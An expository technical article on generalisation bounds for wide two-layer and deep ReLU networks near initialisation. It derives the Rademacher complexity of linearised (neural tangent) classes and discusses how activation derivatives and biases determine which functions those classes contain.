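# Generalisation bounds for neural networks near initialisation, from classes of gradient features

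## Wide networks, linearisation and Rademacher complexity

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Good bounds are hard to prove for neural networks because a network usually has far more weights than training examples. Classical bounds grow with the number of weights, so they often limit the error rate only to something above 100 per cent. Since about 2018, researchers have approached the problem by studying very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values by the end of training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and statisticians understand linear models well.

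### The network and its training

The simplest case has one hidden layer. The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers scaled to length 1, and computes

f_W(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each term in the sum is a neuron, and m is the width. Neuron r multiplies the input by its weight vector w_r and applies the activation function σ. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is "on" for an input x when w_r·x is positive. The signs a_r = ±1 are fixed, and training changes only the weight vectors, which together form the matrix W. Every entry of W starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses the same network but also allows smaller starting weights.

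The data are n input-label pairs (x_i, y_i), drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A loss function scores each prediction against its label. The training risk is the average loss over the n examples. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, which experimenters estimate on held-out data. A generalisation bound is an upper bound on the gap between the two risks.

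Gradient descent lowers the training loss by many small steps, each in the direction of steepest decrease. For the squared loss ½ Σ_i (f_W(x_i) − y_i)², one step with learning rate η changes neuron r by

−η (a_r/√m) Σ_i (f_W(x_i) − y_i) σ′(w_r·x_i) x_i.

The factor 1/√m makes every neuron's step small when the network is wide. The activation derivative σ′ is 1 for a ReLU neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so only the examples that switch a neuron on contribute to its gradient.

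### Why counting weights fails

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, trained without regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting), reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about the same as guessing. The two runs used the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

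The result also held for other networks. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, the closest in shape to f_W, fitted 99.34% of the random labels. A larger Inception fitted 95.20% of random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted varying fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels. As the fraction grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, so the same architecture had very different generalisation gaps. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, but AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to converge on them.

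They supported the experiment with a proof that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on any n distinct inputs. They project the inputs onto a line so that they become n different numbers, and give neuron j a threshold just below the j-th smallest number. The matrix of neuron outputs is then triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible, and for any labels there are output weights that produce them.

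This makes any bound that depends on the architecture alone useless. The classical example is the bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and the resulting bound on the gap is of order √(VC dimension × log n / n). With 1.65 million weights and 50,000 images, the square root of their ratio is already 5.7, but the gap cannot exceed 1. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* point out a second defect, that the bound has the same value whether the labels are true or random. Tighter constants would not fix this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the conflict with classical theory. If the network effectively used a simple class of functions, its gap would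 be small, and the unavoidable failure on random labels would appear as high training error, but it appears only at test time.

Linear methods raise the same puzzle. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on fixed features of the input. Without regularisation, it misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. Gradient descent from zero on a linear model ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, which suggests measuring complexity by the size of the weights instead of their number. However, norms are comparable only between models with the same features. In the same experiments, better preprocessing of the digits halved the test error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

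### The linearised network

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Applied to the weights of f_W around their initial values W(0), it gives

f_W(x) ≈ f_{W(0)}(x) + Σ_r (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r(0)·x) (w_r − w_r(0))·x.

The right-hand side is the linearised network. It multiplies the weight changes by the gradient features of x, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at initialisation. Neuron r contributes the block (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r(0)·x) x. The model is linear in the weights but generally not in x, because σ′(w_r(0)·x) depends on x.

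The linear approximation improves with width, as an order-of-magnitude estimate shows. Let B = ‖W − W(0)‖_F be the distance of the weights from initialisation, and suppose the m neurons share the movement evenly, so that each moves B/√m. Because the output has a factor 1/√m, each neuron changes it by at most about B/m. If the signs line up, as they do under gradient descent, these changes add up to about B, whatever the width. The approximation error comes from curvature and depends on the square of each neuron's movement. One neuron contributes about (1/√m)(B/√m)² = B²/m^{3/2}, and all m together contribute about B²/√m.

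If the activation function's second derivative is bounded by β, Taylor's theorem guarantees that the linearisation error at an input of length 1 is at most βB²/(2√m), without assuming that the neurons share the change in weights evenly. With β = 1 and B = 5, this bound is 0.125 for 10,000 neurons and 0.0125 for a million, while the linear part can change the output by several units. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so its error comes only from neurons that switch on or off between W(0) and W, and bounding it needs a separate argument.

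All this assumes that B does not grow with the width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, proved this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth with squared loss, a fixed training set and a small enough learning rate. Throughout training, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by an amount of order 1/√m. In their experiments on the full CIFAR-10 training set, a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer and its linearised copy followed nearly the same path. The agreement worsened with more training data and improved with more width, so "wide" means wide relative to n.

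### The tangent kernel and the lazy regime

The inner product of the gradient features of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For the two-layer network it is

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (1/m) Σ_r σ′(w_r·x) σ′(w_r·x′).

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output at x changes at the rate −η Σ_i K(x, x_i)(f_W(x_i) − y_i). Each training example therefore contributes to the change in proportion to its current error times its kernel value with x. In a finite network, K depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that in the limit of infinite width, K no longer depends on the random draw and stays fixed throughout training. Their proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smooth activation function. For ReLU, Arora and colleagues work with the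 limiting kernel (x·x′)(π − arccos(x·x′))/(2π), which is ½ when the two inputs coincide, because any given input activates half of all random neurons.

With a fixed kernel, the training errors obey a linear differential equation. Let H be the n × n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. The vector of errors at time t is e^{−ηHt} times the initial vector, so its component along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^{−ηλt}. If all eigenvalues are positive, every component goes to zero, whatever the labels. For the ReLU kernel, all eigenvalues are positive if no two training inputs are parallel. A wide network near initialisation therefore fits random labels too. Linearisation thus reproduces the puzzle of Zhang and colleagues in a model simple enough to analyse how far the weights have to move to fit each set of labels.

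Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to training in which the weights move so little that the gradient features stay nearly constant. They traced it to the scale of the output rather than to the number of weights. If a smooth model's output is zero at initialisation and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by one unit, and the features hardly change over so short a distance. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the difference between the scaled model and its linearisation are both of order 1/α.

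The factor 1/√m in f_W is a scale of this sort. For a two-layer network with a general factor s(m) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues' criterion for laziness is that m·s(m) grows without limit as the network widens. When s = 1/√m, the product is √m and the network becomes lazy. When s = 1/m, the product stays at 1 and the network approaches the "mean-field" limit, in which the weights move substantially and the features change. So the results about linearised networks apply to wide networks scaled in a particular way, not to all wide networks. Chizat and colleagues also reported that convolutional image classifiers do worse when they train lazily.

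### Rademacher complexity

Linearisation replaces the network by a simpler object. To bound its population risk one also needs a measure of how rich a class of functions is, and preferably one that does not count weights. Let F be a class of functions and x_1, …, x_n a sample of inputs. Draw n random signs ε_i, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F is

R_S(F) = E_ε [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) ],

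the average, over random labels, of the best correlation that any function in the class reaches with them. (Some texts, the Washington slides among them, leave out the factor 1/n.) It comes close to being the random-label experiment written as a formula.

A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity zero, because the function cannot adapt to the signs and each ε_i averages to zero. A class that contains a function for every pattern of ±1 labels on the sample has complexity one, because some function always matches all the signs. The class {f, −f}, where f takes values ±1, has complexity about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 for 10,000 examples. Adding the same function to every member of a class does not change the complexity, as Sutherland (2024) shows in *Rademacher Complexity*. The initial output f_{W(0)} of a linearised network therefore does not add to the complexity, however large it is.

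The complexity bounds the generalisation gap through a standard theorem. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the prediction does. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every function f in F satisfies

population risk ≤ training risk + 2 R(F) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R(F) is the average of R_S(F) over samples. One can put in the complexity of the actual sample instead, and the last term becomes 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 these terms come to about 0.012 and 0.041, so the complexity usually decides whether the bound is any use. Because the inequality holds for all of F at once, it is a uniform convergence result. It applies to whichever function the training procedure happens to pick.

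Sutherland's proof replaces the population risk with the risk on a "ghost" sample, a second set of n examples from the same distribution. Because the two samples have the same distribution, swapping the i-th real example with the i-th ghost makes no difference on average, so a random sign can decide each swap. This leaves a correlation with random signs for each sample, which gives the factor 2. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Replacing one example changes the largest gap between population and empirical risk in the class by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far that gap is likely to exceed its mean.

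The proof first gives the Rademacher complexity of the losses, and Talagrand's contraction lemma relates this to the complexity of the functions themselves, which appears in the theorem above. By this lemma, applying an M-Lipschitz function to each output f(x_i), possibly a different one for each i, multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most M. The proof of the lemma handles one example at a time. After averaging over that example's sign with the others held fixed, the output enters only through a difference between two members of the class, which an M-Lipschitz function can stretch by a factor of at most M. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, the complexity of the losses is therefore at most that of the functions, which does not depend on the labels. The classification error is not Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so one bounds it from above by a loss that decreases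 linearly.

### What a class fixed in advance requires

The theorem requires a class F that does not depend on the sample. Suppose F contains only the trained Inception network that memorised random labels. F has zero complexity and the network has zero training error, so the theorem would guarantee almost perfect test accuracy, but the network's actual test accuracy was 9.78%. The theorem does not apply because F was chosen after looking at the labels, and swapping real and ghost examples is no longer valid when the real ones helped to pick the class.

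Classes built around the initial weights pass this test. The weights W(0) are random but independent of the data, so one can draw them first and treat them as given. The gradient features are then a fixed map of the inputs. The radius B needs more care, because how far the weights will move is unknown before training. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to each radius 2^j, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with failure probability δ/2^j. The bound then holds for all these radii simultaneously, with an extra term of order √(j/n), and one can use the smallest radius that contains the trained network.

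At the other extreme, F could contain every function the architecture can represent. Zhang and colleagues argued that its complexity must then be close to one, since training can fit random labels almost perfectly. Twice this complexity, which appears in the bound, is more than any possible error rate, so the bound is vacuous. A useful class must be large enough to contain the trained network but small enough that its complexity is well under one half. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, use the class of linearised networks whose weights lie within a given distance of initialisation, which they call the "neural tangent random feature" class. The distance needed to fit true labels can differ from the distance needed to fit random ones, even with the same architecture, so a bound that depends on distance can in principle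 distinguish the two cases.

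## The class of linearised networks and its complexity

Let φ(x) be the list of all gradient features of an input x at the initial weights, and let V = W − W(0) be the change in the weights. Both have one entry per weight, so md entries for the two-layer network. The linearised class of radius B is the set of functions

F_B = { f_{W(0)}(x) + ⟨V, φ(x)⟩ : ‖V‖_F ≤ B },

where ⟨V, φ(x)⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. All members of the class share the same random initial function and differ only in V.

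### The neural tangent random feature class

Cao and Gu define their class for a ReLU network with L layers of weights, all of which train. The output is √m · W_L σ(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ(W_1 x)). The hidden-layer weights start as normal draws with variance 2/m, and the last-layer weights as normal draws with variance 1/m. The neural tangent random feature (NTRF) class contains every function

f_{W(0)}(x) + ⟨V, ∇_W f_{W(0)}(x)⟩ with ‖V_l‖_F ≤ ρ/√m for every layer l.

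Cao and Gu write R for the size parameter ρ.

The radius ρ/√m shrinks as the network widens only because of the scale of the weights, which start much smaller than those of f_W and have a correspondingly larger effect on the output. Cao and Gu prove that, near initialisation, the gradient with respect to each layer has a norm of order √m, so a movement of ρ/√m can change the output by an amount of order ρ at any width. If the first-layer weights are rescaled to be standard normal at initialisation, a movement of ρ/√m becomes one of ρ/√2, so ρ plays the same role here as B does for f_W.

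In either notation, the movement is tiny compared with the weights. For 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the initial weight matrix of f_W has a norm of about 5,500, and a class of radius B = 5 allows a change of less than a thousandth of that.

### Deriving the trace bound

Hold the sample and the initial weights fixed. By definition,

R_S(F_B) = (1/n) E_ε [ sup over ‖V‖_F ≤ B of Σ_i ε_i ( f_{W(0)}(x_i) + ⟨V, φ(x_i)⟩ ) ].

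The initial output f_{W(0)} drops out, as any fixed function does. The rest is linear in V, so the sum moves inside the inner product:

R_S(F_B) = (1/n) E_ε [ sup over ‖V‖_F ≤ B of ⟨V, u⟩ ], where u = Σ_i ε_i φ(x_i).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits ⟨V, u⟩ to ‖V‖_F ‖u‖, and the choice V = Bu/‖u‖ reaches this limit. The supremum is therefore exactly B‖u‖, and

R_S(F_B) = (B/n) E_ε ‖u‖.

Jensen's inequality now replaces the average length by something easier to compute, because an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives ‖u‖² = Σ_i Σ_j ε_i ε_j K(x_i, x_j), where K is the tangent kernel at initialisation. For i ≠ j the two signs are independent and their product averages to zero. For i = j the product is always 1. Only the diagonal of the kernel matrix H survives:

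R_S(F_B) ≤ (B/n) √(Σ_i K(x_i, x_i)) = (B/n) √(trace H).

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved this bound for kernels in general, well before the tangent kernel was named. Their bound is twice as large only because they define the complexity with a factor of 2/n instead of the 1/n used above.

The width does not appear in the bound. The class has md free parameters, but the derivation uses only the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. The width drops out because we measure V by its Euclidean norm. If we instead limit the sum of the absolute weight changes, the bound in Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, has a factor √(2 log(2p)), where p is the number of features. They also construct a data set with 2^n features on which the complexity does grow like √(log p).

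### How much the bound gives away

Every step before Jensen's inequality is an equality, and Jensen loses at most a factor of √2. Awasthi and colleagues prove this with Khintchine's inequality, by which the average of |Σ_i ε_i c_i| over random signs is at least √(Σ_i c_i²)/√2 for any fixed numbers c_i. They apply it to each coordinate of u separately, taking for c_i the value of one feature on example i. The average length of u is at least the length of the vector of average absolute coordinates, so the coordinates combine into

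(B/(√2 n)) √(trace H) ≤ R_S(F_B) ≤ (B/n) √(trace H).

The average length of u can reach both ends of this range. If the feature vectors of all examples are orthogonal, u has the same length for every choice of signs and the upper bound is exact. If the sample consists of two examples with the same feature vector φ, u is zero for half of the sign choices and has length 2‖φ‖ for the other half. Its average length is therefore ‖φ‖, while the upper bound uses √2‖φ‖.

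So the similarities between different examples, which are the off-diagonal entries of H, can lower the complexity by at most 29 per cent. Two data sets whose feature vectors have the same lengths get nearly the same value, even if one has strong structure and the other has none. When the bound for a given B is too large to be useful, a smaller class is needed, because a more careful calculation of the same complexity will not lower the bound enough.

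### The numbers for a two-layer ReLU network

For f_W and an input of length 1, K(x, x) is the fraction of neurons that are on at x, which is ½ with random fluctuations of about 1/(2√m), or 0.005 for 10,000 neurons. The trace of H is then about n/2, and

R_S(F_B) ≤ B/√(2n), approximately.

Since the fraction cannot exceed 1, the slightly weaker bound B/√n holds for every draw of the initial weights.

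With 10,000 examples, the complexity bound is 0.035 for B = 5 and 0.71 for B = 100. The generalisation theorem doubles the complexity, so the class with B = 100 contributes 1.41 to the bound on a loss that cannot exceed 1. The doubled term reaches 1 at B = √(n/2), which is 71 for 10,000 examples and 158 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. These values do not depend on the number of neurons in the network.

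The usefulness of the bound therefore depends on B. A larger radius lets the class fit the labels better, which lowers the training risk, but it raises the complexity in proportion. Cao and Gu describe the same trade-off for ρ. To reproduce every pattern of ±1 labels on the sample, the class must have complexity at least 1, so B must be at least about √(2n), or 141 for 10,000 examples. The bound is useful only if a much smaller B is enough to fit the true labels.

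### One radius for all weights or one for each layer

F_B limits the movement of all weights together, while the NTRF class limits each layer separately. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, work out the complexity under separate limits. If each of L layers may move by τ, the supremum splits into one supremum per layer, and the earlier steps give

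(τ/n) Σ_l √T_l, where T_l = Σ_i ‖∇_{W_l} f_{W(0)}(x_i)‖².

A joint limit B gives (B/n) √(Σ_l T_l) instead. If all the T_l equal T, the separate limits give τL√T/n and the joint limit gives B√(LT)/n. These agree when B = τ√L, which is the total movement of L layers that each move by τ. The two bounds are therefore about the same when all layers move about equally, but the joint limit is better by a factor of up to √L when nearly all the movement is in one layer.

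Using a separate radius τ_l for each layer never gives a worse bound than the joint limit, because Σ_l τ_l √T_l ≤ √(Σ_l τ_l²) √(Σ_l T_l) by Cauchy–Schwarz. However, the theorem then has to cover a grid of radii chosen before training, with one dimension per layer.

For the deep network of the NTRF class, limiting each layer's weight change separately gives a larger complexity bound than limiting them jointly. At large width m, the last layer contributes m to the squared gradient norm at an input of length 1, and every other layer contributes m/2. The radius ρ/√m cancels the m, so neither bound depends on the width. With separate limits, the complexity is at most (1 + (L−1)/√2) ρ/√n, which is 1.7ρ/√n for two layers of weights and 7.4ρ/√n for ten. A joint limit of the same size gives √((L+1)/2) ρ/√n, or 1.2ρ/√n and 2.3ρ/√n. The bound therefore grows roughly as L with separate limits and as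 √L with a joint limit.

### The ball in the kernel's function space

Writers on kernel methods usually describe the same class without mentioning weights. Every kernel K has a function space, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of the sums Σ_j c_j K(z_j, x) over finite sets of points z_j, together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ_j Σ_k c_j c_k K(z_j, z_k). Bartlett and Mendelson show that every such sum with norm at most B is a linear function of the features with weight norm at most B, because its weight vector V = Σ_j c_j φ(z_j) has squared length equal to the double sum.

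The converse also holds for a network of finite width. Any part of V that is orthogonal to every feature vector has no effect on the output, and removing it only reduces the norm of V. After subtracting the initial function, F_B is therefore exactly the ball of radius B in the function space of the finite network's kernel.

The class of linearised networks differs from the ball in the kernel's function space when "the kernel" means the infinite-width limit. That ball does not depend on the random draw of W(0), and it contains functions that the features of a finite network can only approximate. *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) quantifies the approximation for the related kernel that comes from training only the output weights. Functions in that kernel's space are averages of c(w)σ(w·x) over random weight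 vectors w, for some coefficient function c. If |c| never exceeds γ, where γ is at least 1, then m random neurons with output weights of norm at most γ/√m approximate the function with a mean squared error of order γ²/m. For γ = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the paper's bound on the error is 0.0012 with probability 95%.

### Actual networks in the same weight ball

The real networks f_W with ‖W − W(0)‖_F ≤ B form a different class from F_B, although both classes are parametrised by the same weights. The output f_W(x) is not linear in V, so the random signs no longer combine into a single vector u and the Cauchy–Schwarz step fails. For gradient descent on deep ReLU networks, Cao and Gu bound the complexity of the class of real networks by the complexity of the linearised class plus the largest linearisation error on the sample.

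The width m enters through this second term, which shrinks like 1/√m for a smooth activation function. In the earlier example with B = 5 and 10,000 neurons, the upper bound on the linearisation error is 0.125, more than three times the complexity of F_B on 10,000 examples, which is 0.035. Although the complexity of the linearised class does not depend on the width, it describes only wide networks well.

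### Features of the last layer only

Some papers that compare trained networks with "random feature" models use a similar-looking class with different features. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that stochastic gradient descent on a wide two-layer network does nearly as well as the best predictor of the form Σ_r u_r σ(w_r(0)·x) with ‖u‖ ≤ C/√m. In these predictors, the first layer stays frozen and only the output weights u vary. E and colleagues use the same kind of predictor. Its features are the outputs of the neurons, which are also the derivatives of the network with respect to its output weights. F_B for f_W contains none of them as separate features, because the signs a_r are not trained. Yehudai and Shamir also use the name "random features" for the gradient features of the first layer.

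The radius C/√m shrinks with m for the same reason as ρ/√m. The typical size of each neuron output does not depend on m, so the m outputs together form a vector of length proportional to √m, which the factor 1/√m cancels. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) uses the same scaling for models with learnable activation functions. It limits the weights on s random features to norm 2/√s and obtains a complexity of order 1/√n, independent of s.

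For two-layer networks, the NTRF class uses the derivatives with respect to both layers as features, so it is richer than a class with last-layer features alone. Cao and Gu conclude that their guarantee is sharper, because it compares the trained network with the best function in a larger class. They call the comparison informal, since the initial weights follow different distributions across the papers and the activation functions are not all the same.

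Rademacher complexity is nearly the same for the two kinds of features. Suppose the output weights of f_W could move by a total of B while the first layer stayed frozen. The squared length of the feature vector would be (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r(0)·x)², which is about ½ for an input of length 1, because applying ReLU to a standard normal variable halves its mean square. The bound is again B/√(2n).

When both layers train, the scaling determines which features matter. E and colleagues study Σ_r a_r σ(b_r·x) with initial output weights ±β and unit first-layer weight vectors b_r. Its tangent kernel is the last-layer kernel plus β² times the first-layer kernel. With β = 1/√m, the first-layer part becomes negligible in a wide network, and they prove that the network's output stays within order 1/√m of the last-layer model throughout training. The factor 1/√m in f_W does not have this effect because it scales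 the derivatives with respect to both layers equally.

The first-layer and last-layer classes differ in the functions they contain. ReLU satisfies σ(z) = zσ′(z), so a neuron's output is a linear combination of its d gradient features, with the initial weights w_r(0) as coefficients. Changing the output weight of neuron r by u_r therefore has the same effect on the linearised network as changing its first-layer weights by v_r = a_r u_r w_r(0). Since w_r(0) has length about √d, the first-layer class contains every last-layer function, but at a radius about √d times as large, which is a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. The reverse inclusion fails in general, because the last layer has only one adjustable coefficient per neuron, compared with d in the first layer.

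## How activation derivatives enter the class

The complexity bound for the linearised class uses only the lengths of the gradient features, but the functions in the class depend on the full features. The feature block of neuron r is (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r(0)·x) x, the input times a single number. Moving the weights of neuron r by v_r therefore adds (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r(0)·x) (v_r·x) to the output of the linearised network, a linear function of x weighted by the activation derivative. For ReLU, this derivative is 1 on one side of the hyperplane w_r(0)·x = 0 and 0 on the other. The m hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and the linearised network is linear in x within each region. At the hyperplane of neuron r, its slope changes and its value can jump by up to ‖v_r‖/√m, because v_r·x need not be zero there, whereas the ReLU network is continuous.

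### The kernel and its values

The tangent kernel of f_W is x·x′ times the average of σ′(w_r(0)·x) σ′(w_r(0)·x′) over the m neurons. The initial weights are independent draws, so as the width grows this average approaches its expectation, and the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)], with w ~ N(0, I).

For ReLU the expectation is the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters, and its direction is uniform on a circle. The directions that switch the neuron on for x form a half circle. Those for x′ form another half circle, rotated by the angle θ between the inputs. The two overlap in an arc of length π − θ out of 2π, so

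K(x, x′) = (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π), where θ = arccos(x·x′).

This is the limiting kernel that Arora and colleagues use. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) derives it by a similar rotation and writes it as x·x′(½ − θ/(2π)).

For x = x′ the kernel is ½. For orthogonal inputs a quarter of the neurons are active on both, but x·x′ is zero, so the kernel is 0. For inputs 30° apart it is 0.866 × 150/360 = 0.361, and in a network of 10,000 neurons the random initialisation changes this value by about 0.004.

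The jump in σ′ makes the features sensitive to small changes in the input. If two inputs are at angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the neurons is on for exactly one of them. For small θ, these neurons account for nearly all of the squared distance between the two feature vectors, which is therefore about θ/π. At one degree, the inputs are 0.017 apart and their features are 0.076 apart. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the tangent kernel approximates better but gives weaker guarantees of smoothness than the kernel that arises when the first layer stays fixed.

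### What remains without the derivative

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, consider the feature map (u_1 x, …, u_m x), where u is any fixed vector of length at most 1. It has as many entries as the gradient features but no activation derivative. A weight vector V with blocks v_r gives the function Σ_r u_r (v_r·x), which equals v·x for v = Σ_r u_r v_r. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the length of v is at most that of V. The md weights therefore produce only linear functions of the d input coordinates, and data that these features separate by some margin are also linearly separable by at least that margin.

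The difference matters for data such as the noisy XOR distribution, which Lei and colleagues take from earlier work. One of the first two coordinates of each input is zero, and all the others are ±1/√(d−1). The label is +1 if the second coordinate is zero and −1 if the first coordinate is zero. If x is in the data, so is −x, with the same label. A linear function averages to its constant term over such a pair. That term would have to be positive for one label and negative for the other, so no linear function classifies all the data correctly. With the ReLU derivative in the features, a weight change of norm at most 1 classifies every point correctly with a margin of at least 1/(60d) in the limit of infinite width.

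The trace bound does not reflect this difference. If we replace σ′ by the constant 1/√2, the kernel becomes x·x′/2. This has the same diagonal as the ReLU kernel, so the bound is B/√(2n) for both classes and their true complexities differ by at most 29 per cent. The class without the derivative contains the linear functions β·x with ‖β‖ up to B/√2. The ReLU class contains them only up to B/2, as the next calculation shows, but it also contains nonlinear functions.

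### What the ReLU derivative adds and leaves out

Away from zero, the ReLU derivative is σ′(z) = ½ + ½ sign(z). The constant ½ contributes linear functions of x. The sign part contributes terms of the form sign(w_r(0)·x)(v_r·x), which are even in x because both factors change sign when x does. At any width, every member of the linearised class is therefore the sum of the initial function f_{W(0)}, a linear function and an even function. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) splits the activation function in the same way, writing ReLU as x/2 + |x|/2.

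A power series of the kernel gives the price of each function. With t = x·x′,

K = t/4 + (t² + t⁴/6 + 3t⁶/40 + …)/(2π).

If a kernel contains a term c·t^p, its function space contains (β·x)^p with norm at most ‖β‖^p/√c. For ‖β‖ = 1, a linear function needs a weight movement of 2, a square at most 2.5 and a fourth power at most 6.1. The general bound of Arora and colleagues is 3p‖β‖^p for p = 1 and for even p, which gives 3, 6 and 12. The XOR label equals (d−1)(x_1² − x_2²), where x_1 and x_2 are the first two coordinates. By the same series, it needs a movement of at most 3.5(d−1).

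Odd powers above the first are missing from the series. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) works out the consequences for inputs spread uniformly on a circle. The kernel is then a sum of cosines, and the coefficient of frequency k measures how easily the class represents cos(kψ), where ψ is the position on the circle. The coefficients are ¼ for k = 1, 2(k²+1)/(π²(k²−1)²) for even k from 2 upwards, and 0 for odd k from 3 upwards. The network therefore cannot represent cos(3ψ), although it can represent the faster oscillation cos(4ψ).

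Basri and colleagues fitted a network of 2,000 hidden neurons without biases to 51 points on the curve cos(3ψ), training only the output weights. The fit passed through every point but was badly wrong between them, while the same procedure worked for cos(4ψ). This is consistent with the kernel matrix H having only positive eigenvalues when no two inputs are parallel, because cos(3ψ) and cos(48ψ) have the same values at 51 evenly spaced points, so a combination of high even frequencies can match the sample. In the first-layer class of infinite width, this match requires a weight movement of about 72, compared with 8 for cos(4ψ). When Basri and colleagues trained the first layer by gradient descent instead, the error on odd frequencies had not fallen significantly after 1,800 steps.

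Adding a trainable constant, the bias, to w_r·x inside each neuron fixes the problem. The derivative of the output with respect to the bias of neuron r is (a_r/√m) σ′(w_r(0)·x), without the factor x. Its nonconstant part is proportional to sign(w_r(0)·x), which is odd. With the biases starting at zero and the extended input (x, 1) rescaled to length 1, the kernel becomes (x·x′ + 1)(π − θ)/(4π). The coefficient is then 1/(π²k²) for each odd frequency k ≥ 3, so cos(3ψ) takes a movement of 9.4. In the experiments of Basri and colleagues on two-layer networks with biases, the number of training steps needed grew as k^1.94, close to the k² expected from these coefficients.

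*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that with a bias the ReLU kernel is universal at every depth, so functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on the sphere. The omission is therefore specific to the simplified network. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) points out that a network with a bias is equivalent to a bias-free network whose inputs all have the same nonzero value in one coordinate. Any data set with such a coordinate avoids the omission.

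### Size and variation of the derivative

The activation derivative affects a generalisation bound in two ways. Its size determines the trace, because K(x, x) = E[σ′(z)²] for a standard normal z when x has length 1. Its rate of change as the weights move determines the linearisation error, through the largest value of |σ″| if the activation is smooth.

The table compares four cases for n = 10,000 and B = 5. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

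| Activation | K(x, x) | Complexity bound | Largest value of \|σ″\| | Functions in the class, apart from f_{W(0)} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 0.500 | 0.035 | undefined at 0 | linear plus even |
| tanh, no bias | 0.464 | 0.034 | 0.77 | odd |
| GELU, no bias | 0.456 | 0.034 | 0.80 | linear plus even |
| ReLU, trained bias, on only above 2 | 0.046 | 0.011 | undefined at the threshold | even and odd |

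The first three activations have almost the same trace and complexity bound, but their classes contain quite different functions. The derivative of tanh is even, so each feature σ′(w·x)x is an odd function of x, and the linearised tanh network without biases cannot classify the XOR data. GELU has the same gap as ReLU, because its odd part is also x/2.

Comparisons of K(x, x) between activations also depend on how each activation is scaled. Doubling σ doubles every gradient feature and quadruples the trace of the kernel matrix, but each function then requires half the weight movement. A smaller average slope improves a bound only if the distance from initialisation does not grow enough to cancel the gain.

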